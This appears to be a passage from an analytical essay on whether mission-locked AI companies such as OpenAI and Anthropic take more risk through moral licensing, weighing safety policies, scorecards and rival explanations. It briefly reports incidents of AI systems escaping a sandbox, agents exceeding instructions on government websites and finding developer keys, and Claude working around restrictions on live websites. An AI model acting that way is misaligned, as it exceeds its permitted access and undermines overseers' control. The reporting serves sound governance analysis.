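Some conduct falls in between. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. The fundraising is growth, while the computing power is closer to risk because Anthropic will use some of it to train stronger models. Anthropic will also use a lot of it to serve customers, and the total doesn't show the split.

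Weakened promises are the easiest kind of risk to find, but counting them is unfair to companies that make promises. Four of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, have never published a frontier safety policy, so they have none to weaken. A company that makes ten promises and abandons three may still be more careful than one that made none, so a company's level of caution matters as well as whether it is rising or falling.

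### OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In its 2018 charter, it promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. It also promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control.

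The board used that control in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to replace him but couldn't use it and keep the company together. It didn't attribute the dismissal to a dispute over safety, so the episode is better evidence of how much pressure the mission lock could withstand than of how much risk the company was taking.

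In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the for-profit company. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, and in May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman announced that it would keep control. OpenAI completed a different reorganization in October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. A safety committee of the Foundation continues to oversee safety practices at both.

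The Future of Life Institute puts the Foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion and notes that the Foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a certain value. A benefit trust would have no such stake. The Foundation's directors can't keep the gains for themselves, but they have promised $25 billion for medical research and for making society more resilient to AI, and they will have more to give away if the company grows. In the thrift industry, managers without a share in the gains were more cautious than those with one.

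OpenAI's promises about particular models are in its frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under this policy, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the policy also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are needed, but senior management can overrule the group.

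OpenAI revised this policy in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Under the 2018 charter, a rival's progress could lead OpenAI to stop competing, whereas under the revised policy a rival's release could lead it to relax its own requirements. The two don't strictly conflict, because the charter concerns a careful rival and the policy a careless one, but a promise is much weaker if it depends on what the least careful competitor does.

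Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) also objected that OpenAI had replaced mandatory tests of whether a model could spread disinformation with voluntary ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. If those reports are right, OpenAI is testing its models less thoroughly, which clearly increases risk. But OpenAI also tightened one practice in the same revision by promising to start publishing reports on how well its safeguards work.

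OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" by staff. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI's rivals may be no better.

In 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models more than once. It halted development in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

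The second halt came in September, when OpenAI paused training of its latest models just after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). At the Department of Education, the agents found developer keys for accessing government data but gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised not to resume training until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

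These pauses are evidence of caution, because a company that stops training gives its competitors time to catch up. But each pause followed an incident, and a company that had moved more slowly might not have needed to pause.

In a June 2026 post, OpenAI also called for an institution that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when necessary. The Decoder pointed out that in the same post the company listed building an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals, which would probably speed up development.

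On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would loosen the limits as safety methods improved, and each would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore doesn't yet restrict OpenAI. But if other companies accepted it, it would also restrain careless rivals, which no company can do alone.

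### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 the company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors. Under the original plan, the trust would gain, within four years, the power to elect a majority of the board, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement.

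By October 2026, the trust hadn't fully used its power to choose a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes a board of seven seats, four of which the trust could fill. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive casting the deciding vote in a tie. The trust could gain a majority by filling the vacant seat. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check exactly how stockholders could undo it.

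The 2026 filing changed who could overrule whom at Anthropic. It describes five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust elects a majority of the directors. A single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and employees have their own class of stock, which carries votes on a few questions. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors therefore have little power to push Anthropic toward profit, but the mission now depends heavily on people who already work there.

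Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a separate document that is easier to change. Under the 2024 version, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trust has no veto of its own, though it could use its directors to block a change.

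Anthropic keeps a public log of every version since the first, in September 2023. The last column of the table below is a judgment about each change, not Anthropic's description.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on the promises |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Required tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, and split the one for AI research in two | Somewhat tighter |
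| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard must stop | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Made the promise to pause conditional, and added risk reports and published safety goals | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, and that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Little change |
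| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it admitted that it had fallen short of the first version in several ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses had posed at most a minimal risk to safety. A three-day delay is trivial, and few companies would have reported it, but Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval between tests, arguing that rushed tests are worse.

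Version 2.2 changed only a footnote, but the change narrowed Anthropic's security standard eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The most important change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a weaker promise to consider pausing, which depends partly on what competitors do. One of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

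*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, is more favorable. It praises the new risk reports, although these still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, it favors a company being honest about its constraints over leaving in place a promise it won't follow. That is a fair point, but a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were getting closer to the thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although the policy didn't yet require one.

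Anthropic's handling of its models was mixed too. In April 2026 it gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. This restriction cost it sales. In June it released a related model, Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department may have been too strict, but it was an outside body with access to classified information, and it thought the release too risky.

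Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Institute's reviewers still criticized its other military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school. When journalists asked about one such strike, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the model.

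In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed similar behavior by its agents and paused training in response.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's share filing told investors that its business would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and that it wouldn't slow down alone. But a month later, it did slow down slightly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic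 had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay.

Six weeks is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei claims, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with employee-like access, who might be able to confirm such claims in future.

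### xAI

Musk's lawyers registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company. A month later it became a benefit corporation with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it dropped this status without announcing it. No trust, charity or regulator had the power to stop the company's owners from making either change.

The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI still described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI in November 2024, and did so again in May 2025. Its lawyers may have failed to update a standard description. Either way, the company could present itself as having a public mission a year after it had dropped the legal duties of a benefit corporation, and nobody seems to have noticed until journalists reported it.

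xAI's safety record is poor. The Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, described "gaping holes" in its testing, and criticized its chatbot, Grok, for producing sexual images of real people, including minors. Its published safety policy doesn't connect dangerous test results to decisions about release. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026.

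We can't tell from this record whether benefit status made xAI bolder or more careful. The company held the status for only 13 months, while it was building its first models and had little safety policy to compare with later ones.

### How companies without a mission lock compare

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to ordinary for-profit companies, and both have weakened their published frontier safety policies in much the same way as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute found that all four companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. All four have also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

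For its summer 2026 scorecard, the Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, such as testing and safety policy, though not every expert graded every area. The experts could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important among the 37. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the area scores, with an A worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0.

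One of the six areas is governance, and one of its four indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A company with a mission lock therefore earns credit for the lock itself, which biases the overall score as a measure of how the company behaves. The table's fourth column leaves governance out. Its figures are rough calculations from the published letter grades, so they can be compared only with one another.

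| Company | Mission lock | Overall score | Average without governance | Safety policy | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefit corporation and trust | 2.66 | 2.5 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Benefit corporation and nonprofit parent | 2.28 | 2.1 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | None | 2.01 | 2.0 | C | C+ |
| Meta | None | 1.32 | 1.0 | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Dropped in 2024 | 0.65 | 0.5 | D | D− |

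Anthropic still leads when the governance grade is excluded, but OpenAI is only about a tenth of a point ahead of Google DeepMind, which is too little to mean much. All three companies received the same grade for testing. Google DeepMind and Meta, the two companies without a lock, differ from each other much more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind do.

The Institute also rated companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously. On a scale from 0 to 10, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Only the two mission-locked companies have published their full policies, which lets outsiders check them. But the contents of Google's policy, as Google described them in the survey, were about as good.

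Companies earn these grades mostly for what they disclose. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue strengths that are hard to document, such as a healthy safety culture. A company could also earn the best grade while building the most dangerous model, because the experts graded precautions rather than the remaining danger. Even so, the highest grade for preparing for extreme risks was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. Reviewers described both companies as racing toward recursive self-improvement.

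Microsoft isn't among the nine companies, so it has no comparable score.

Laws now require some of the same precautions from every large developer, whatever its structure. California, for example, protects employees who report catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with such laws, including the European Union's AI Act. As these laws take effect, the companies' precautions should become more alike, which will make any effect of a mission lock even harder to see.

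Employees' views don't divide neatly by company structure either. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, but also the chief scientist of Meta, which doesn't have a mission-locked structure.

### The mission as a reason to build

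The most direct evidence of licensing would be an executive citing a charter or trust as a reason to accept a particular risk. No published internal document or testimony appears to contain such a statement. But both companies have publicly cited their missions as reasons to build powerful AI at all.

OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made a related argument that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it.

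*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest version of this argument. Amodei thinks the danger of AI depends on who builds it and how. In his view, a careful company can develop safety methods that others copy, attract employees who care about safety, and so push its rivals to match it, which makes overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. He adds that this works better for the leading company, but admits "a real tension" because a company that leads also speeds up the whole field.

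Amodei's argument doesn't depend on anyone feeling morally licensed. If he is right about how rivals respond, building frontier AI could be the careful choice. But Anthropic could use the same argument to defend almost any step that keeps it in front, including one that would look reckless at another company. To test the argument, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic has improved rivals' precautions and how much it has sped up the arrival of dangerous models. Amodei gives examples of improved precautions, such as companies that adopt a safety practice after losing recruits because they lacked it, but he doesn't estimate the speedup.

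The argument also rests on the company's mission and skill rather than its legal structure, so an executive at Google DeepMind could make it too. In its filing, Anthropic presents the trust as a way to balance its goals responsibly, not as a reason it can take more risk.

### What so few companies can show

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two mission-locked companies among the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded, took the top two places. This would happen by chance about 3% of the time (one in 36) if every order were equally likely, but other differences between the companies made some orders more likely than others. The top three companies are also among the richest and most technically advanced, and can afford large safety teams. The founders of both mission-locked companies were also worried about AI before they chose a structure, and the companies might have published detailed safety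 policies without a mission-locked one.

Comparing each company with itself over time would remove some of these differences, as it did in the studies of ordinary companies' good works, but there is little to compare. Anthropic announced its trust in the same month as its first safety policy, so it has no record under that policy from before the trust. OpenAI allowed itself to loosen its requirements six months before its 2025 reorganization and paused training twice after it. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the new structure made OpenAI more careful, but by 2026 its models had also become capable of causing the incidents that led to the pauses.

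A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened important promises, so a mission lock doesn't guarantee that a company will keep them. Google DeepMind and Meta weakened theirs without a lock, so companies don't need one to do so. Anthropic also delayed a training run when no incident had forced it to, so a mission-locked company can sometimes choose caution to its own disadvantage. To estimate whether a lock makes either behavior more or less likely, researchers would need many more companies, or locks adopted for reasons unrelated to how much the founders cared about safety.

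## Whether the AI record points to licensing or to something else

Critics have argued that Anthropic's concern for safety helps its staff excuse risks they would object to at another company. Defenders reply that the company has good reasons for taking those risks. Neither side seems to have used the term moral licensing, and nobody appears to have tested the idea at any AI company.

### The argument that a safety mission gives permission

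Ben Thompson's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 essay in the newsletter Stratechery, comes closest to describing a moral license. In Thompson's view, Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that nobody else takes superintelligence and its dangers seriously enough, and this belief "excuses decision after decision".

Two of his examples come from the release of Fable 5. Anthropic planned to secretly make the model less helpful to people building competing models, explaining that it didn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It later decided to pass such requests to an older model and tell the user. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days, including data it had promised businesses it wouldn't store, and said it needed the data to prevent misuse. Both policies could also help Anthropic commercially.

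This resembles moral credentials, but Thompson relies on public decisions. Licensing requires a feeling of virtue to come before the decision and change it. The public record would look the same if executives had chosen each policy for commercial reasons and thought of the safety reason afterward.

Other critics object to how Anthropic used its promise to pause, which it weakened in February 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes several of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He thinks they benefited hugely by "getting social license to work at Anthropic". Ruben Bloom recalls that in 2022 employees justified their part in the race by telling him Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says the scaling policy became the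 reason not to worry after the company abandoned that position.

Mowshowitz adds that many people who feared AI had accepted the policy as a compromise. They reasoned that Anthropic could go ahead now because it would stop later if it couldn't make its models safe. That is close to prospective licensing, in which a promised good deed excuses present conduct.

These are critics' recollections of private conversations, and Habryka was asking because he already suspected Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise. A social license is also permission from other people, so it is closer to observer leniency than to self-licensing. The promise may not have made employees feel freer to take risks, but it could still have increased risk if it persuaded worried colleagues and friends to stop objecting.

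### What the defenders say

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that vague rules leave room for motivated reasoning, in which people talk themselves into the conclusion they want, but argues that a firm rule written years in advance may turn out to require the wrong thing.

Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in a gray zone, where they can't make a good case that the risk from their models is low but have no compelling evidence that it is high. He gives the example of Anthropic, which turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if Anthropic alone paused in this situation, others would probably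 treat the pause as a false alarm and carry on.

He also says that getting one company to pause alone was never a main goal of such policies. In 2023 he helped METR, a research organization that tests AI models, develop the idea, and METR's first post on it allowed companies to continue if others were rushing ahead. But he concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself.

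The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concedes much more in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which he wrote in 2025 before starting work there. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and he doesn't think its medical and economic benefits justify any company taking that risk. He argues that the only viable justification is that someone else may build superintelligence anyway.

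Anthropic relies on the same justification. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its models, calls its work on a dangerous technology "a calculated bet". Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) summarizes the reasoning: powerful AI is coming regardless, so safety-focused developers should stay at the frontier instead of leaving it to less cautious rivals.

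### Telling a reason from a bias

People can judge the argument about less cautious rivals on its merits, because it depends on facts. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careless company builds the most powerful AI first and 6% if a careful company does. Suppose also that a careless company is certain to win unless the careful one joins the race. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 8%. But another competitor also makes everyone hurry. Joining still reduces the risk if the hurry adds one percentage point, but increases it if the hurry adds three.

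These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But someone who accepts the argument should be willing to change course if the estimates change. Carlsmith says Anthropic may at some point need to drop out of the race, and that he wishes he were more confident it would.

Moral licensing is a bias because the good deed has little or no bearing on the danger. A benefit trust that a company set up in 2023 doesn't show whether this year's model could help someone make a weapon. An executive who worries less about the model because of the trust is making a mistake, even if the release turns out well.

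But a biased person can still use a good argument. Executives who are proud of their company may be too quick to assume it is the careful one. Carlsmith reports hearing that Anthropic's staff overestimate how much their company differs ethically from an ordinary one, though he couldn't judge this from outside. He also warns that some people say AI is coming anyway when they just want to take part.

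Asking people about their motives won't settle whether licensing explains the record. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee wrote that owning company shares didn't seem to affect their decisions, and that they couldn't recall thinking about the shares when arguing for something that would cost Anthropic money. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that this was a risk. A moral license would be at least as hard to notice in oneself as the influence of owning shares.

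### Other explanations for the same conduct

Several other mechanisms could explain why a mission-locked company takes a risk. Each makes at least one prediction that sets it apart.

| Explanation | Why the company takes the risk | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | Leaders feel that the mission has proved their goodness | Reminding them of it makes them bolder, even if they think the danger is the same |
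| Competitive pressure | Delay would cost customers, staff and investment | Leaders hurry as much to beat a careful rival as a careless one |
| Selection | Founders already set on building AI choose such structures | The founders' earlier plans predict the risks, and adopting the structure changes nothing |
| Careful-developer argument | Leaders think a careless rival would do more harm | Leaders hurry only when the rival is careless |
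| Risk compensation | Safeguards make the technology seem less dangerous | A trusted safeguard leads to bolder releases, even at a company without a mission |

Moral consistency predicts the opposite of licensing: reminding leaders of the mission should make them more careful.

Competition is the explanation with the most direct support. Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause without having a mission lock, so pride in a mission lock can't explain their decisions. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how little Anthropic's restraint achieved in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Executives at other companies could reasonably conclude that refusing would lose them the business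 without changing what the military could do.

Competition can also raise risk in small steps, even if no one involved feels morally licensed. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines policies under which a company judges a model by how much risk it adds to what rivals have already released. The company may consider a small addition acceptable, but the additions can accumulate. For example, if each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, ten releases in a row at that limit would raise the risk by 63%.

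Pressure and licensing could also work together, with companies using their mission to excuse compromises motivated by competition. Mission-locked companies should then compromise more readily than others under the same pressure. The comparison with Google DeepMind and Meta shows no sign of this, though four companies are far too few to rule it out.

Selection is also a plausible explanation. Carlsmith notes that Amodei worked on early GPT models, so he was already advancing AI before Anthropic had a trust or a charter. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, includes Habryka's view that ideas from people worried about AI played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind now belongs to Google and has no mission lock. The same worry may therefore lead some people both to build AI and to protect their company's mission,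 without the protection causing any of the risk.

Some critics doubt there was much sincere concern for safety to begin with. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and is now dropping it. Leaders who never meant their promises would have no guilt to relieve, and so no need for a license. They would probably be careful only when customers or the public could see it. Giving up a Pentagon contract seems expensive for advertising, although a reputation for principle can also be worth a lot of money.

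There is also some evidence for consistency. Karnofsky believes the scaling policy made it harder to jailbreak Anthropic's models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards, to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The work required many teams with other priorities. Because the policy set a clear goal and put an officer in charge of it, he says, those teams did things they wouldn't otherwise have done. He helped run this effort, so he isn't a neutral witness. A written rule can also coordinate people who have no particular wish to live up to a moral self-image.

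The next level of the old policy seemed to have the opposite effect. It would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought this impossible in the time available without something like a pause, perhaps for years, and the urgency disappeared. As GovAI explains, Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have been so burdensome. On this account, the promise motivated people while the burden of keeping it was tolerable, but distorted their judgment when they couldn't keep it.

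### When safeguards encourage risk

Risk compensation is easy to confuse with licensing because both can make a company bolder after it does something for safety. But licensing changes how people feel about themselves, while risk compensation changes how dangerous they think the activity is. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely canceled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

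Phil Trammell applies the idea to AI in *Notes on risk compensation*. In his simplest model, other people do an amount of safety work *S*, and a company then chooses how capable a system to release, *C*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

e^(−*C*/*S*),

so it falls as the system becomes more capable and rises with more safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the company's payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI would be than a catastrophe. A catastrophe has a payoff of zero. The company does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or by releasing nothing if *S* is smaller than *k*.

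Suppose *k* is 1 and safety work, *S*, is 2. The company chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 61%. If safety work doubles to 4 and the company releases the same system, the chance rises to 78%. But the company now prefers a capability of 3, which lowers the chance to 47%, so the extra safety work has made a catastrophe more likely.

This result depends on the company always gaining from more capability. Trammell uses airplanes as a comparison. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. In the example above, a company without the technology to exceed a capability of 1 would have to keep the full safety benefit.

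Trammell guessed that compensation was weak when he wrote, because safety concerns barely held AI companies back, but that it could grow stronger as systems became more useful and more dangerous. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed training over safety. This suggests that safety concerns had begun to limit them and that better safeguards might now speed up development.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a review by Hedlund, which found that compensation depends on whether people can see the safety measure, whether they think it works, whether they have a motive to change their behavior, and how much control they have. A safeguard built into a model could easily meet all four conditions, since executives know about it, believe in it, profit from a release and decide when to release. A benefit trust is just as visible to them, but it doesn't make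 any particular model safer, so it gives them less reason to compensate.

The release of Fable 5 looks more like risk compensation than licensing. Thompson describes the model as a version of Mythos with guardrails. The government ordered it suspended, apparently after Amazon reported a way around the guardrails. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws. Whether or not the guardrails were adequate, Anthropic released the model because it trusted them, and that decision didn't require its leaders to feel virtuous.

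### How little a loosened promise shows

Critics often treat a loosened promise as a sign that the mission has corrupted judgment. It is weak evidence of licensing because the other explanations predict it nearly as well. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that licensing makes mission-locked companies take more risk. They expect such a company to loosen a safety promise with probability 0.7 if licensing is at work and 0.6 if only the rival explanations are. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. After the company loosens a promise, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

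0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.62 = 0.23.

The belief rises from 20% to about 23%. Reaching 50% would take nine independent cases like this. The actual cases are far from independent, because the companies compete and some have made a pause depend on what the others do.

Even 0.7 may be too high. Publicly withdrawing a safety promise looks more like an open violation than a judgment call, and the credentials theory predicts no licensing for open violations. If licensing predicted this observation with a probability of only 0.5, the belief would fall to 17%.

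A good experiment would be much more informative. Suppose it had an 80% chance of showing a licensing effect if licensing occurs and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A positive result would raise the probability that licensing occurs from 20% to 80%.

### Studies that could tell the explanations apart

To separate these explanations, researchers could adapt the experiment suggested earlier, in which managers decide whether to release a product after an ambiguous safety test. All the managers would read about the same company, charter and rival. Just before deciding, one group would read a reminder that presented the charter as something the company had achieved, and a second group would read one that presented it as a duty the company still had to fulfill. A third group would read about a new safeguard, and a fourth would read a neutral memo. The managers would also estimate how dangerous the model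 was.

If managers reminded of the achievement were bolder than those who read the neutral memo, but did not estimate the danger to be lower, that would point to licensing. If the safeguard made managers bolder by lowering their estimate of the danger, that would be risk compensation. The managers should explain their choices to a panel, because Rotella and colleagues found the strongest signs of licensing in people who knew others were watching.

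An AI company could run a more realistic version, using real decisions, by randomly varying the reminder at the top of its internal risk-review forms. Two hundred decisions, split evenly between a charter reminder and a neutral text, would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.40 standard deviations. The test would probably miss a small effect, though several companies could pool their results. People might also discuss the different forms.

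Researchers could also study when companies make risky decisions. The public record contains only a few large decisions, but a company's internal records would show every shortened test, waived requirement and delayed release. If licensing occurs, such decisions should become riskier soon after the company adopts or celebrates a structure, compared with decisions at rivals in the same months. If selection is the explanation, the level of risk should not change. Structures that outsiders forced on a company would be especially useful to study, because its leaders would have less reason to feel proud of them and its founders couldn't have chosen them to suit their plans. Few such cases exist, though, and timing could mislead researchers if a company adopts a structure just as it begins riskier work.

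Release memos are another source of evidence because they record the reasons people gave at the time. Trained readers who didn't know the company or the date could sort the arguments by what they cite, such as test results, a rival's plans, the strength of a safeguard or the company's good character. Licensing would be more plausible if people cited the company's character mainly when the test results were ambiguous, and if they then approved riskier releases. But few people would write that their past goodness excuses a risk, and many would word their memos more carefully if they expected outsiders to read them. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic might be able to compare the memos with what people say in meetings.

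### Safeguards against a license that may not exist

Given the conditions that seem to favor licensing, leaders could guard against it by treating the mission structure as a standing obligation instead of an achievement. For example, a board could ask each year which decisions the trust had changed, and leave the trust's existence out of any argument for releasing a model. The evidence for these precautions is weak. It comes mostly from small experiments on how people think about their own good deeds. Many of those experiments had no neutral control group, and nobody has tested these precautions in a company.

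Companies could also leave less room for interpretation. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI should have applied certain safeguards to a model. OpenAI said its policy was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. No independent body had the power to settle the question before the release. If credentials mainly help excuse ambiguous acts, such a body would make them less useful.

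The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. That would reduce ambiguity, but the company might then avoid finding out that a model had crossed a threshold, as Karnofsky's experience with the old policy suggests. Having outsiders run the tests would help prevent this. Outside testing would also help if the risk came from competition or misplaced trust in a safeguard, so the case for it doesn't depend on licensing being real.
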